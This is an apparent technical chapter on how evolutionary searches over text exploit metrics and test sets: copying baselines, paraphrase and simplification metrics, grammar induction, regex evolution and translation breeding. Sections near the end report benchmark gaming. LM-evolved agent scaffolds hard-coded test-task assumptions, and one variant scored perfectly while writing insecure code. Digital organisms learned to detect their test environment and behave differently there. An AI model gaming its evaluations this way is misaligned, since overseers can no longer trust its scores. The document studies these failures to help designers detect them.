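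Constant outputs do best when the answers are unevenly distributed. If 80% of the messages in a test set are not spam, a program that always answers "not spam" is right 80% of the time, and a grammar that accepts every string gets full marks on a test set of only valid sentences. Constant outputs score lower on free text, but they can still gain some points from stock phrases. *Polly Want a Cracker* (2019), a study of copying in paraphrase datasets, compared other questions with one about hiring two private detectives to spy on each other. An unrelated question about the earth colliding with a black hole had a BLEU score between 0.2 and 0.25 because both questions began "what would happen if", while a genuine paraphrase that began "would i be able to hire" scored between 0.15 and 0.2. To find a strong constant output for a test set, the designer can try each target answer on every case and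 keep the one with the best overall score.

### How well copying does on real tasks

The fullest measurements come from text simplification. In *Revisiting non-English Text Simplification*, Ryan, Naous and Xu (2023) assembled 27 datasets in 12 languages, each pairing sentences with simpler versions. They fine-tuned a language model, mT5, on the target dataset, on all the data in the same language, or on all the data. They also scored two trivial outputs, the original sentence unchanged and the same sentence with the last 20% of its words cut off.

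On 19 of the 27 datasets, the unchanged sentence had a higher BLEU score than every fine-tuned model reported. The second metric, SARI, is higher when the output makes the same changes as the reference, and the fine-tuned models usually scored well above the unchanged sentence on it. Both metrics here run from 0 to 100. ASSET is an English dataset, and Simpitiki is a very small Italian one.

| Output | ASSET, BLEU | ASSET, SARI | Simpitiki, BLEU | Simpitiki, SARI |
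|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input unchanged | 92.8 | 20.7 | 95.2 | 32.5 |
| Last 20% of words cut | 88.1 | 29.7 | 74.5 | 32.0 |
| Fine-tuned models | 81.2 to 88.3 | 36.0 to 42.8 | 24.4 to 36.3 | 20.1 to 24.3 |

Ryan and colleagues used BLEU only to check grammar and meaning, and a high score for the original sentence is reasonable for that purpose. If BLEU were the fitness function in a search for simplifications, it would favour leaving most of these sentences unchanged.

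A score from a neural network can have the same bias. *Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation in Many Languages via Zero-Shot Paraphrasing* (2020) scores a translation by the probability a paraphrasing model assigns to it, given a reference translation. The average log probability per token (a word or part of a word) was −0.303 for an exact copy of the reference and −2.187 for a good human paraphrase, so the copy's tokens were on average about 6.6 times as probable. This does little harm when judging translations, since a translation identical to the reference deserves a high score. But if the same model were used to score paraphrases, with the input in place of the reference, an unchanged copy of the input would outscore a good human paraphrase.

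### Rescaling so that copying scores zero

The simplest remedy is to subtract what copying earns and stretch the remainder back to a scale that ends at 1:

F′ = (F − F_copy)/(1 − F_copy)

For the sentence about school, F_copy is 26/28. "She gos to school every day" has an F of 27/28, so its rescaled score is 0.5, while copying gets 0 and the correct sentence gets 1. Substituting the edit-distance formula gives

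F′ = 1 − d(output, target)/d(input, target)

The score no longer depends on sentence length, only on how much of the original distance to the target remains. A human reader will find this figure far more informative than 0.93 or 0.96.

Rescaling may not change the search, though. If the designer calculates one average F over the whole test set and then rescales it, every candidate keeps its rank, and tournament selection will choose the same parents as before. In the five-sentence example, copying now scores 0 and the "s" rule −1.5, so copying still ranks higher. Rescaling does help when selection is proportional to score. Before rescaling, a perfect program would leave only about 1.4% more offspring than a copying one. Afterwards, copying scores 0 and leaves none, provided the designer also raises negative scores to 0.

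Rescaling each sentence separately and then averaging does change the ranks, but a one-edit mistake then lowers a sentence's score by a full point if the sentence needed one edit and by only a twentieth of a point if it needed 20. If the sentence needed no edits, the formula divides by zero.

One way to handle correct sentences is to score them separately from faulty ones, with 1 for leaving a sentence alone and 0 for altering it, and weight the two groups equally. In the example, copying scores 0 on the faulty sentence and 1 on the correct ones, an average of 0.5. Adding "es" to every second word scores 1 and 0, which also averages 0.5. Because the "es" rule ties with copying, selection no longer removes it systematically, and mutation only has to add the condition about "She" to reach a perfect score.

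Equal weighting undervalues the correct sentences that make up most real text. For example, if 20 of 100 sentences contain errors, a program that corrects all 20 but damages half of the rest scores 1 on the first group and 0.5 on the second. Its average of 0.75 easily beats copying, but its output has 40 faulty sentences instead of the original 20. A designer who uses equal weights to guide the search should therefore test the winning program on text with the usual proportion of errors.

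### Penalising similarity to the input

Paraphrasing requires new wording, so its researchers have mostly dealt with copying by subtracting credit for resemblance to the input. The best-known metric of this kind is iBLEU, which Sun and Zhou proposed in 2012:

iBLEU = α × BLEU(output, reference) − (1 − α) × BLEU(output, input)

The weight α sets the balance between matching the reference and avoiding the input. *Investigating the use of Paraphrase Generation for Question Reformulation* (2022) sets it at 0.7, based on human evaluation. A copy has a BLEU score of 1 against the input, so it receives the full penalty of 1 − α. A rewrite with no overlap with the input therefore beats a copy only if its BLEU against the reference is less than (1 − α)/α below the copy's. That margin is 0.43 when α is 0.7 and 0.11 when α is 0.9.

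iBLEU's penalty for copying isn't always large enough. Niu and colleagues found that on a dataset of duplicate questions from Quora, copying the input beat every model on iBLEU, BLEU and ROUGE. On another dataset, ParaNMT, copying scored lowest, so a designer can't assume that a result from one test set will hold on another.

They proposed a replacement called BERT-iBLEU. Let B be the output's similarity in meaning to the input, as measured by BERTScore, which compares words using a language model's numerical representations of them. Let s be the BLEU score between output and input. With the weights that Niu and colleagues chose, the metric is

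BERT-iBLEU = 5/(4/B + 1/(1 − s))

This is a weighted harmonic mean, which is low whenever either of its parts is low. For a copy, 1 − s is zero, so the whole score is zero however high B is. When Niu and colleagues compared metrics with human raters on which of two paraphrases was better, BERT-iBLEU matched the raters' choices 68.9% of the time, against 45.3% for BLEU and 39.4% for iBLEU. They had also used BERT-iBLEU to choose among candidates while building their model, so the comparison isn't entirely independent of the metric.

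A search could still trade meaning for novelty under this formula. A close paraphrase with B = 0.95 and s = 0.5 scores 0.81, while a looser one with B = 0.8 that shares no four-word sequence with the input (s = 0) scores 0.83.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Paraphrasing by Simulated Annealing*, put a copying penalty directly into the objective of a non-gradient search. Their method, UPSA, starts from the input sentence and repeatedly replaces, inserts or deletes a word. It tries to maximise

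f = f_sem × f_exp × f_flu

The first factor, f_sem, measures how well the candidate preserves the input's meaning. It combines the similarity of the whole sentences with the similarity of the worst-matched keyword, so losing even one keyword lowers the score considerably. The second, f_exp = (1 − BLEU(candidate, input))^S, penalizes overlap with the input. The exponent S, which they set to 1, controls the strength of the penalty. The third, f_flu, is the probability of the candidate under a language model.

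Multiplying the factors matters because each trivial output does well on some of them. An unchanged copy has a perfect f_sem and, if the input was fluent, a good f_flu, so it might win if the designer added the factors instead. Multiplication makes its total score 0 because its f_exp is 0. The fluency factor multiplies one probability per word, so it favours short sentences and would be at its maximum for an empty output, which only f_sem penalises.

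Liu and colleagues removed the penalty, f_exp, in a test on 2,000 Quora questions. BLEU rose from 18.48 to 21.17 and both reported ROUGE scores also rose, while iBLEU fell from 12.41 to 11.93. A designer who looked only at BLEU and ROUGE would have concluded that the penalty was harmful. BLEU and iBLEU also peaked at different annealing temperatures, a setting that controls how readily the search accepts worse sentences. Liu and colleagues attributed this difference to a colder search making fewer edits, which can raise BLEU.

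An exact copy is easy to exclude, but near-copies are harder. Suppose the input is "the committee will publish its final report on housing next week" and the candidate is "the committee will release its final report about housing next week". The candidate replaces only the fourth and eighth of eleven words with synonyms, but this leaves no four-word sequence from the input intact. Plain BLEU therefore falls to 0, and the candidate gets the maximum f_exp. Smoothing BLEU's zero counts would reduce this effect but not remove it. Liu and colleagues report that UPSA mostly edited words and kept the original syntax. They attribute this to the difficulty of searching all possible sentences and to a similarity measure that responds poorly to very different wordings. The high f_exp available for small changes may also have contributed.

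The penalty also discourages keeping words that should stay. Niu and colleagues point out that a good paraphrase should copy names and other key information exactly. In UPSA, names and rare words sometimes disappeared during the search, and the language model rarely generated them again. Liu and colleagues therefore let the search copy words back from the original sentence, and iBLEU dropped by about a point when they removed this feature.

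A similarity penalty is the wrong remedy for grammar correction. The right answer to "She go to school every day" is nearly identical to the input, and the right answer to "They walk to school together" is the input itself, which UPSA's objective would score as 0. Rejecting only exact copies doesn't work either, because a program can get around the rule by adding a full stop, and "She go to school every day." still scores 0.89 by edit distance.

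### Scoring the changes

The remaining option is to credit the changes that the reference makes. SARI (2016) does this for simplification by comparing the input, the output and the reference. It calculates separate F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for the words that the output adds, keeps and deletes, then averages the three. At the level of single words, the reference in the grammar example adds "goes", deletes "go" and keeps the other five words.

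| Output | Add | Keep | Delete | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She go to school every day | 0 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.30 |
| She to school every day | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| She gos to school every day | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| She goes to school every day | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The full metric repeats the calculation for sequences of two, three and four words, but a copy still scores zero for additions and deletions when the reference makes both, so it can get at most a third of the available points. This explains the odd result on Simpitiki, where the reference sentences were so close to the originals that copying scored 32.5 on SARI, near the maximum of 33.3 for a copy, and the models lost more points by making unwanted changes than they gained from correct ones.

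In the second row of the table, deleting the verb gets as high a SARI score as nearly correcting it. *Semi-Supervised Text Simplification with Back-Translation and Asymmetric Denoising Autoencoders* (2020) warns that SARI rewards deletion, so an output that differs greatly from the input can score well even if it is ungrammatical or irrelevant. Ryan and colleagues' results support this. Cutting off the last fifth of every sentence, regardless of content, gave a higher SARI than copying the input on 25 of the 27 datasets. On the Basque dataset it scored 32.6, against 32.8 for the trained model.

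The 2020 paper dealt with this by choosing the model with the best SARI among versions with a BLEU of at least 20 on one dataset and 70 on the other. SARI gives copies a low score, and BLEU gives a low score to outputs that have lost most of the sentence. Truncated sentences can still pass both tests. On ASSET, they have a BLEU of 88 and a higher SARI than copies, so the designer would also need to set the SARI threshold above the score for truncation.

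A stricter version would score only the words that should change. For the sentence about school, it would check whether "go" became "goes". A copy then scores 0, but a program that returns only the word "goes" could get full marks, so the fitness function still has to check the rest of the sentence. The reference also has to contain every acceptable change, because a check for "goes" would reject "She went to school every day", which is good English. Sentences that need no change are again a special case, because there are no expected changes to check and the designer has to decide how to score a program that leaves the sentence as it is.

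Researchers still use these metrics, usually in combination. *Translate or Simplify First* (2026) describes SARI as widely used for simplification and BERTScore as a more recent addition for assessing meaning. It cites surveys that recommend using several measures because none captures simplification quality alone. For paraphrasing, *Action Controlled Paraphrasing* (2024) keeps iBLEU as its primary metric because a simple copy can score well on BLEU. *EASSE* (2019), a toolkit for evaluating simplifications, reports how many outputs exactly match their inputs, how much shorter the outputs are, and the proportions of words added and deleted. An evolutionary search could record these figures for every generation with almost no extra computation, and a rapid rise in exact matches would show that copying was spreading through the population even while the average score was still improving.

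## Choosing examples that cannot be memorised or guessed

A program can exploit the particular examples in its test set even when rules forbid copied, empty and constant outputs. If the right answer to every example is "yes", a program that accepts everything gets a perfect score. If the same examples are used in every generation, a program can store their answers and look them up. On new text, the first program accepts nonsense, and the second fails on anything it hasn't stored.

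### Accepting everything and listing the sample

Grammar induction, the task of working out a language's rules from sample sentences, shows both shortcuts, memorising and guessing. In one miniature language, each sentence is one or more a's followed by the same number of b's, like nested brackets. The sample is "ab", "aabb", "aaabbb" and "aaaabbbb". A grammar generates a sentence by rewriting the symbol S until only a's and b's remain. With the rules S → aSb and S → ab, for example, S can become aSb, then aaSbb, then aaabbb.

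If the fitness function is the share of the sample that a grammar accepts, the grammar above scores 4 out of 4. So does a grammar that accepts every string of a's and b's, as does one with four rules that each produce a different sample string.

The obvious remedy is to add negative examples, strings that the grammar should reject. *Grammatical Inference II* describes a genetic algorithm that infers grammars from both legal and illegal strings. A single illegal string, such as "ba", exposes the grammar that accepts everything, but it has no effect on the list, which rejects everything except the four sample strings. The choice of negative examples also matters. If every illegal string has a "b" before an "a", a grammar that accepts any number of a's followed by any number of b's will still get full marks. Excluding that grammar requires a near miss such as "aab".

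### Charging for the length of the grammar

The minimum description length principle penalises both shortcuts without needing negative examples. It selects the grammar that gives the shortest complete description of the sample, counting the rules and the choices needed to produce each string from them.

To count in bits, suppose that rules use four symbols: S, a, b and a marker for the end of a rule. Each symbol takes two bits. The left side of every rule is S, so there's no need to write it. Producing a string means choosing a rule at each step, which takes one bit if there are two rules to choose from and two bits if there are four.

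| Grammar | Rules | Bits for the rules | Bits for the four strings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | S → aS, S → bS, S → a, S → b | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| List the sample | S → ab, S → aabb, S → aaabbb, S → aaaabbbb | 48 | 8 | 56 |
| Matching pairs | S → aSb, S → ab | 14 | 10 | 24 |

The grammar that accepts everything has short rules, but encoding the sample with it takes two bits per character because it gives no information about which character comes next. The list takes only two bits to identify a string, but its rules contain the whole sample. Counting both the rules and the encoded sample, the intended grammar is much shorter than either.

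More data can change the result. If each of the four strings appeared 18 times and nothing longer ever did, the list would win, with 192 bits to the matching-pairs grammar's 194. That is reasonable, because under that grammar we would expect to have seen some longer strings by then.

Keller and Lutz (1997), in *Evolving stochastic context-free grammars from examples using a minimum description length principle*, built this trade-off into a fitness function. They explain the method in *Learning Stochastic Context-Free Grammars from Corpora Using a Genetic Algorithm*. Each rule has a probability, so a grammar G gives every string a probability, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sample C. Maximising that number alone would favour a list with exactly the right frequencies. Keller and Lutz therefore look for the grammar that maximises

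P(C | G) × P(G)

where P(G) is a prior probability that is higher for grammars with fewer and shorter rules. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum like the totals in the table.

They give an example corpus of 998 strings from the same miniature language, ranging from 595 copies of "ab" to five copies of a string with six a's and six b's. With the best possible probabilities, a list would encode these strings in about 8 fewer bits than the matching-pairs grammar, but the list's rules would take 82 more bits by the symbol count used above.

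In their experiments, the genetic algorithm started from a large set of possible rules and evolved a weight for each, where a weight of zero meant the grammar didn't use the rule. They tried six formal languages and counted a run as successful if its fitness passed a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. All ten runs succeeded on matching a's and b's and on balanced brackets. Only two of ten succeeded on palindromes over a two-letter alphabet, although several others came close.

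A small amount of over-acceptance can survive. One grammar produced only palindromes of even length, as intended, except that a spurious rule also let it produce "aba", with a probability of about 3%. This fitness function penalises a grammar for accepting wrong strings only through the probability they take away from right ones, so a small error lowers fitness only slightly.

Keller and Lutz also limited memorising by allowing each grammar only as many intermediate symbols as the handwritten grammar for the same language. They point out that a designer can't do this when the target grammar is unknown. Their method was too slow for grammars with more than about eight of these symbols, so its success on toy languages is little evidence that it would work on English.

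### Evolved regular expressions

A more practical example is extracting dates or web addresses from text with a regular expression, which is a pattern that a computer can search for. In the usual notation, \d stands for any digit, so \d\d-\d\d-\d\d finds "21-07-04". The two shortcuts here are a pattern that extracts the whole text and a pattern that lists every training example, separated by "or" signs.

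Bartoli, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2016), in *Inference of Regular Expressions for Text Extraction from Examples*, evolved such patterns by genetic programming. They scored each candidate on three measures:

- precision, the share of its extractions that exactly match a wanted one
- character accuracy, the average of the share of wanted characters it extracts and the share of unwanted characters it leaves alone
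- the length of the pattern, which should be small.

A pattern that extracts everything or nothing gets a character accuracy of only 0.5, however little of the file is wanted text. The equal weighting of faulty and correct sentences described earlier works in a similar way.

Bartoli, Davanzo and colleagues' earlier system, described in *Automatic Synthesis of Regular Expressions from Examples* (2014), used a single measure of performance alongside length and could handle only one extraction per example. The new measures allow for several, and distinguish complete extractions from partial progress.

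Bartoli and colleagues judged the final patterns by their F-measure, another name for the F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of wanted pieces found). When they also used the F-measure to guide the search, the resulting patterns scored much worse on it, and on one task they couldn't extract a single correct piece of text. Bartoli and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a score based on complete extractions gives no credit for small improvements. A measure that is right for judging the result can therefore be a poor guide for the search.

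#### How the system discourages a list

Suppose the training set has 24 dates of eight characters each. A list of them takes 215 characters, and `\d\d-\d\d-\d\d` takes 14. If both extract exactly the wanted text, the short pattern wins because it is better on length and no worse on anything else. But if the short pattern also picks up one part number that looks like a date, neither is better on every measure. In such cases the system ranks precision first, which would favour the list.

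Other parts of the design make lists harder to build. The search can't use the "or" operator, so a candidate can't join 24 dates together. Bartoli and colleagues removed the operator because it led to poor solutions, probably by making the search space too large. Words are available as ready-made pieces only if they occur in more than 80% of the wanted extractions, so "http" can be included when the task is to extract web addresses, but not one person's surname when it is to extract authors.

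Some tasks do need alternatives, such as extracting dates, which come in many formats. For these, Bartoli and colleagues used a procedure they had introduced in *Learning Text Patterns using Separate-and-Conquer Genetic Programming* (2015). The system evolves one pattern and keeps it only if all its extractions from the training text are correct. It then removes the examples that pattern handles and evolves another for the rest. At the end it joins the patterns with "or". In principle this could still produce one pattern per example, but each search has a chance to find a pattern that covers many.

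Finally, the search uses only about half of the labelled examples. The system runs 32 searches from different random starting points and picks the pattern with the best F-measure on both halves together. A pattern that only listed the examples used in the search would miss most of the others.

#### Results on new text

Bartoli and colleagues tested the system on 20 extraction tasks, using 24, 50 or 100 labelled extractions for learning and the rest of the data for testing. The table gives F-measures as percentages, averaged over five repetitions.

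| Task | Learning data, 24 examples | New text, 24 examples | New text, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP addresses in log files | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Web addresses in web pages | 99.2 | 90.9 | 95.6 |
| Headings in HTML | 99.2 | 91.2 | 97.2 |
| Dates in US Congress bills | 64.5 | 50.0 | 69.7 |
| Phone numbers in emails | 97.7 | 48.3 | 35.8 |

On most tasks, the patterns worked nearly as well on new text as on the learning data, so they can't have been lists of memorised examples. The exception was phone numbers, where the patterns were too broad. With 100 examples, they found 98.3% of the phone numbers in new emails, but only 22.7% of what they extracted was a phone number.

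Bartoli and colleagues found no strings in the learning data that looked like phone numbers but weren't, so nothing in the data pushed the search to distinguish phone numbers from other strings of digits. More examples of the same sort didn't help, but the F-measure rose to about 85% when they used about 80% of the data for learning.

The 2014 system scored 90.2% on the same task with 100 examples. Bartoli and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to overfit, since patterns that closely fitted the known phone numbers matched less of the other text. Experienced human users, who saw only 24 examples, averaged 91.0%. They presumably knew what a phone number looks like without any negative examples. A designer with the same knowledge can write the missing negative examples by hand, choosing strings that resemble phone numbers, such as order numbers, dates and prices.

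### Regularities the designer didn't intend

A program can also get the right answers without storing them or accepting everything, if the examples contain an accidental pattern. The clearest recorded case, recounted by Lehman and colleagues, is an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune that used food rather than text to test neural networks that learn during their lifetime. Each network was presented with a series of edible and poisonous objects, and was supposed to learn which were which from the reward or punishment it received for eating them.

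The experimenters had randomly changed which objects were edible in each generation so that evolution couldn't build memorised answers into the networks. High-scoring networks still evolved with almost no connections, and they ignored most of the information about the objects. This was possible because the experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could do the opposite of whatever had worked last time and be right indefinitely. Randomising the order solved the problem.

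A text task could easily contain the same flaw. If a file of film reviews alternates between favourable and unfavourable ones, an evolved program that keeps its memory from one review to the next could label them all correctly without reading any. Shuffling the reviews removes this pattern, but not patterns within the text, such as a date at the start of every unfavourable review because they all come from the same website. A useful check is to replace each text with blanks or random words and keep everything else the same. If the program still beats chance, it is relying on something other than what the reviews say.

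### Repairs that fit only their tests

Researchers had an early chance to count such failures in automated program repair. Systems like GenProg generate many candidate patches and accept one that passes all the available tests. GenProg once "repaired" a sorting program by making it return an empty list.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined GenProg's results in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. GenProg had reportedly fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real programs, but they found correct patches for only two. Mistakes in the testing scripts explained part of the difference, because the scripts accepted many patches that gave the wrong output on the tests. Most of the patches amounted to deleting functionality. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that could only delete functionality, and it produced at least as many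 correct patches as GenProg.

In *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues used one set of tests to guide automated program repair and an independent set to judge the results. The patches were unlikely to increase the share of independent tests that a program passed. If the program already passed most of its tests, a patch was as likely to break a test as to fix one. Repairs were better when the guiding tests covered more of the program's behaviour. Novice programmers also overfitted, and the automated systems did no worse.

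These figures are old, and repair systems now often use language models to write the patches, but passing the tests still doesn't guarantee a sound repair. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark in which an agent must fill in missing code in a real C or C++ project without leaving a known vulnerability. The starting agent, which used Gemini 3.6 Flash, passed the functional tests on 66.7% of 30 tasks, but it both passed the tests and blocked the known attack on only 46.7%. About three in ten of the solutions that worked were therefore still insecure.

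### Agent scaffolds fitted to the search tasks

Yu and colleagues wanted to improve the agent's scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around the language model. In each generation, a language model read about the current scaffold's failures and then edited the scaffold. They compared their method, Harmony Harness, with two existing systems: Meta-Harness, which rewrites the scaffold as a whole, and the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which they ran with functionality and security combined in a single reward.

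Several scaffolds from the DGM runs hard-coded assumptions about the bugs typical of the search tasks. One assumed that every vulnerability was an out-of-bounds read (reading past the end of a block of memory) reached through code that decodes UTF-8 text. Another always tried a series of fixes for out-of-bounds writes. Each assumption was right often enough on the 30 search tasks to raise the score.

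Yu and colleagues then tested the finished scaffolds on 30 new tasks with the same families of crashes and 30 with different families. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to the share of attacks blocked, compared with the original scaffold on the same tasks, averaged over three runs. One task is worth 3.3 points.

| Method | Search tasks | New tasks, familiar crashes | New tasks, unfamiliar crashes |
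|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | +16.6 | +3.3 | +3.3 |
| DGM | +20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmony Harness | +36.6 | +26.6 | +20.0 |

DGM's improvement disappeared even on new tasks with familiar types of crash, so its scaffolds had probably fitted narrower details of the 30 search tasks, such as their text encodings, as well as the mix of crash types. On a second benchmark, which involved building web applications, DGM kept about a third of its security gain on the most unfamiliar tasks, and Harmony Harness kept half.

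Moving a scaffold from one benchmark to the other was a harder test. Scaffolds from Meta-Harness did worse than the original, while those from Harmony Harness did better. In one direction, 39.3% of solutions were both functional and secure with Meta-Harness, compared with 42.9% for the original and 57.1% with Harmony Harness. In the other direction, the figures were 36.7%, 46.7% and 70.0%.

#### A perfect score for insecure code

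One variant of Harmony Harness did much better than all of these on the search tasks. It let the editing model read the grader's raw error messages, and it accepted any new scaffold that didn't reduce the functional pass rate. The winning scaffold scored 100% for both functionality and security, but Yu and colleagues inspected the code it produced and found that it wasn't secure.

The grader had run the code and tried the attacks, and the scaffold could not alter the grader's files. Yu and colleagues attributed the failure to accepting scaffolds based on the same tasks the model was trying to improve on. Detailed error messages probably made this worse, because they show the model what a particular test checks as well as whether the code passed.

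#### Separating general methods from particular facts

Harmony Harness tries to prevent hard-coding by storing general methods apart from facts about one benchmark. An operation called "generalize" looks for misplaced material. For example, if general code contains a fixed file path, the operation either moves that path to the benchmark's own folder or replaces it with a step that finds the file at run time. Only the general part of the scaffold transfers to a new benchmark.

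Yu and colleagues credit this operation for the absence of hard-coded crash types in their runs, but they tested it directly on only six of the search tasks. Adding it raised the best score by one task in each of two comparisons, which doesn't show that it helps on new tasks. A broader experiment gives better evidence. Rewriting the whole scaffold gave 35.0% functional and secure solutions on the new tasks, compared with 58.3% from editing tools, skills and control logic separately. Yu and colleagues also had a language model screen each edit for signs of overfitting. They designed a test of this screen with planted faults but report no detection rates.

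### Changing the examples during the search

A designer can draw new examples in every generation instead of hiding some until the end. If each generation uses 100 sentences chosen at random from 10,000 labelled ones, a program that has stored the answers to one batch will on average find only one of those sentences in the next, so storing answers adds almost nothing to its fitness score.

New batches also make the scores noisier. On a batch of 100, the score of a program with a true accuracy of 80% will typically be off by about four points. The designer should therefore score parents again on the same batch as their offspring, so that a parent doesn't survive because its batch was easy. Random sampling also doesn't remove a pattern that runs through all 10,000 sentences. If 80% of the sentences are not spam, about 80% of each batch will not be spam either.

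Lehman and colleagues report a case in which fresh inputs helped but weren't enough. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. He measured each mutant's speed in a separate test environment and removed it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds still rose, because the test environment always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared.

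Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as in the normal environment. The organisms could no longer recognise the test, but some evolved to perform the speed-boosting tasks only part of the time. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing. He finally solved this by tracking speeds along each line of descent in the normal environment and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. Repeating the random test would also have helped, because an organism with a 50% chance of passing once has about a 0.1% chance of passing ten independent tests.

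#### Lexicase selection

Lexicase selection leaves the examples alone and changes how the algorithm uses their scores. To choose each parent, it

1. puts the test cases in a random order
2. keeps only the candidates with the best score on the first case
3. keeps only the best of those on the second case, and so on
4. stops when one candidate is left, or picks one at random if several remain after the last case.

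In the earlier example with one faulty sentence and four correct ones, tournament selection tends to remove the rule that adds "es" to every second word, because copying the input gets more exact matches. Lexicase selection puts the faulty sentence first in a fifth of its random orders, which immediately eliminates programs that copy the input. If no other program corrects that sentence, the "es" rule supplies about a fifth of the parents, however rare it is in the population. The rule can therefore survive long enough for mutation to add the missing condition about "She".

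Helmuth, Spector and Matheson (2015) found in *Solving Uncompromising Problems with Lexicase Selection* that genetic programming solved several programming problems more often with lexicase selection than with tournaments. They did not measure resistance to shortcuts. Lexicase selection can't stop a program that has stored every answer, because that program wins whatever order the cases are considered in. It even helps preserve a program that has stored the answer to a single hard case. Lexicase selection also needs a separate score for each case, so it won't work with a metric that gives only one figure for the whole test set.

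#### Tests that evolve against the programs

A designer can also evolve the tests, so that programs gain fitness by passing tests and tests gain fitness when programs fail them. If most grammars in the population accept every string, an illegal string such as "aab" gains fitness as a test. If most grammars only list the sample strings, a longer legal string such as "aaaaabbbbb" gains fitness.

In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) evolved tests alongside programs for a task outside language. The programs were sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that should put any 16 numbers in order. His best network needed 65 comparisons when the tests didn't evolve and 61 when they did, while the best network known at the time needed 60. However, when tests evolve, old cases can disappear once every program passes them,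 and the programs may then lose the ability to handle those cases. Keeping an archive of past tests reduces this risk.

For most language tasks, the main difficulty is finding the right answer to a new test. A computer can easily check whether 16 numbers are in order or whether a string has equal numbers of a's and b's. But when evolution produces a new sentence to translate, it doesn't also produce a correct translation, and if the sentence is meaningless, every program may fail on it. Someone therefore has to write the answers, or the designer has to restrict the tests to changes with a known effect on the answer, such as replacing one person's name with another throughout the text.

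## Scoring text with automatic metrics

Automatic metrics rank ordinary translations and summaries fairly sensibly, but a search produces much stranger text and keeps whatever the metric overrates.

### Counting words and letters

The best-known form of ROUGE counts how many of the reference's words appear in a summary, ignoring their order. Suppose the reference is "the court cleared the minister after the bank accused him". The output "the bank cleared the minister after the court accused him" contains all ten of the reference's words and seven of its nine adjacent word pairs, but swaps the roles of the court and the bank.

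A summariser has no access to the reference summary, but it can predict many of the words in it, because words that are frequent in an article tend to appear in its summaries too. It can then build a summary greedily, always adding the word that is likely to raise the score most. Sjöbergh showed in 2007 that greedily built summaries could score well on ROUGE even though people would not consider them good.

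A substitution cipher replaces each letter of a message with another, using the same replacements throughout. Codebreakers can attack it with hill climbing, a non-gradient search that starts with a random key, swaps two letters in it, and keeps the swap if the decrypted text looks more like English. They often score this resemblance by how common the text's letter sequences are in English.

Gibberish can score higher than the true message on this metric. For example, "jump by dawn" has ten different letters, so for every other string of ten different letters, some key will turn the encrypted version into that string. One of these roughly 19 trillion strings is "therandiso". Each of its nine letter pairs is more common in English than the corresponding pair in the true message, so hill climbing would choose it over the true message. Longer messages reduce the problem because letters recur,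 and a wrong key that makes one part look like English usually makes another part look less like it.

Counting dictionary words would identify the true message more reliably, but it would give almost no credit to a key with half its letters right. The codebreaker can use letter pairs to guide the search and then compare the best results by counting dictionary words, much as Bartoli and colleagues used one measure to evolve regular expressions and another to judge them.

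### Breeding translations

In *Breeding Machine Translations*, Jon and Bojar (2023) evolved English translations of Czech sentences against several metrics. For each sentence, they took the 20 best translations from an ordinary neural system's usual search for probable translations, plus 20 random samples from the same system. They made 50 copies of each of these 40 translations, for a population of 2,000.

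They stored each translation as a list of tokens with an empty slot after every token, and added more empty slots at the end until all the lists had the same length. Each generation then had three steps:

1. For every candidate, the algorithm drew two others at random and made the highest scorer of the three a parent.
2. It paired the parents and, with a probability of 10%, cut both lists at the same random point and exchanged the parts after the cut.
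3. It replaced each token with a random one with a probability of one divided by the length of the list. It could also insert a word by filling an empty slot, or delete one by emptying a slot, but at a tenth of that rate.

After 300 generations, the algorithm returned the best candidate. Depending on the run, the replacement words came from the 40 original translations, from a dictionary translation of each Czech word, or from a general list of English words.

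The fitness function used one or more of four metrics: BLEU, ChrF (which compares sequences of characters instead of words), and two versions of COMET, one that uses a reference translation and one that uses only the source and the output. Jon and Bojar held out four more: BLEURT and UniTE, which are also learned metrics, and two other versions of COMET. They trusted UniTE most because it was the newest and came from a different team than COMET.

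In practice, a translator has no reference for a new sentence. Jon and Bojar therefore scored each candidate h against the original translations y₁ to y₄₀ as though these were references, using metric M:

F(h) = (M(h, y₁) + … + M(h, y₄₀))/40

Choosing the output with the highest average is called minimum Bayes risk decoding. It can also pick the best of the original 40 without any evolution, which gives a useful baseline. (The version of COMET without a reference doesn't need the average.)

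#### Results for single and combined metrics

The table shows the average scores on two held-out metrics for 150 sentences. Higher is better on both.

| Fitness function | Source of new words | UniTE | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, the system's own first choice | none | 0.300 | 0.707 |
| Best of the original 40 by BLEU and both COMETs | none | 0.369 | 0.726 |
| ChrF | original translations | 0.021 | 0.598 |
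| BLEU | original translations | 0.285 | 0.704 |
| COMET with references | original translations | 0.337 | 0.718 |
| COMET without a reference | originals and dictionary | 0.032 | 0.602 |
| COMET without a reference | English word list | −0.326 | 0.535 |
| BLEU and both COMETs | original translations | 0.395 | 0.717 |

Evolving translations to maximize ChrF or the reference-free COMET made them much worse on both held-out metrics. Using BLEU did little harm because the search changed little, and only 9% of the final translations were new. Jon and Bojar explain that when a metric only compares a candidate with the other candidates, the most typical one already scores best, so there is no pressure to alter it. This explanation fits BLEU better than ChrF, for which 73% of the final translations were new.

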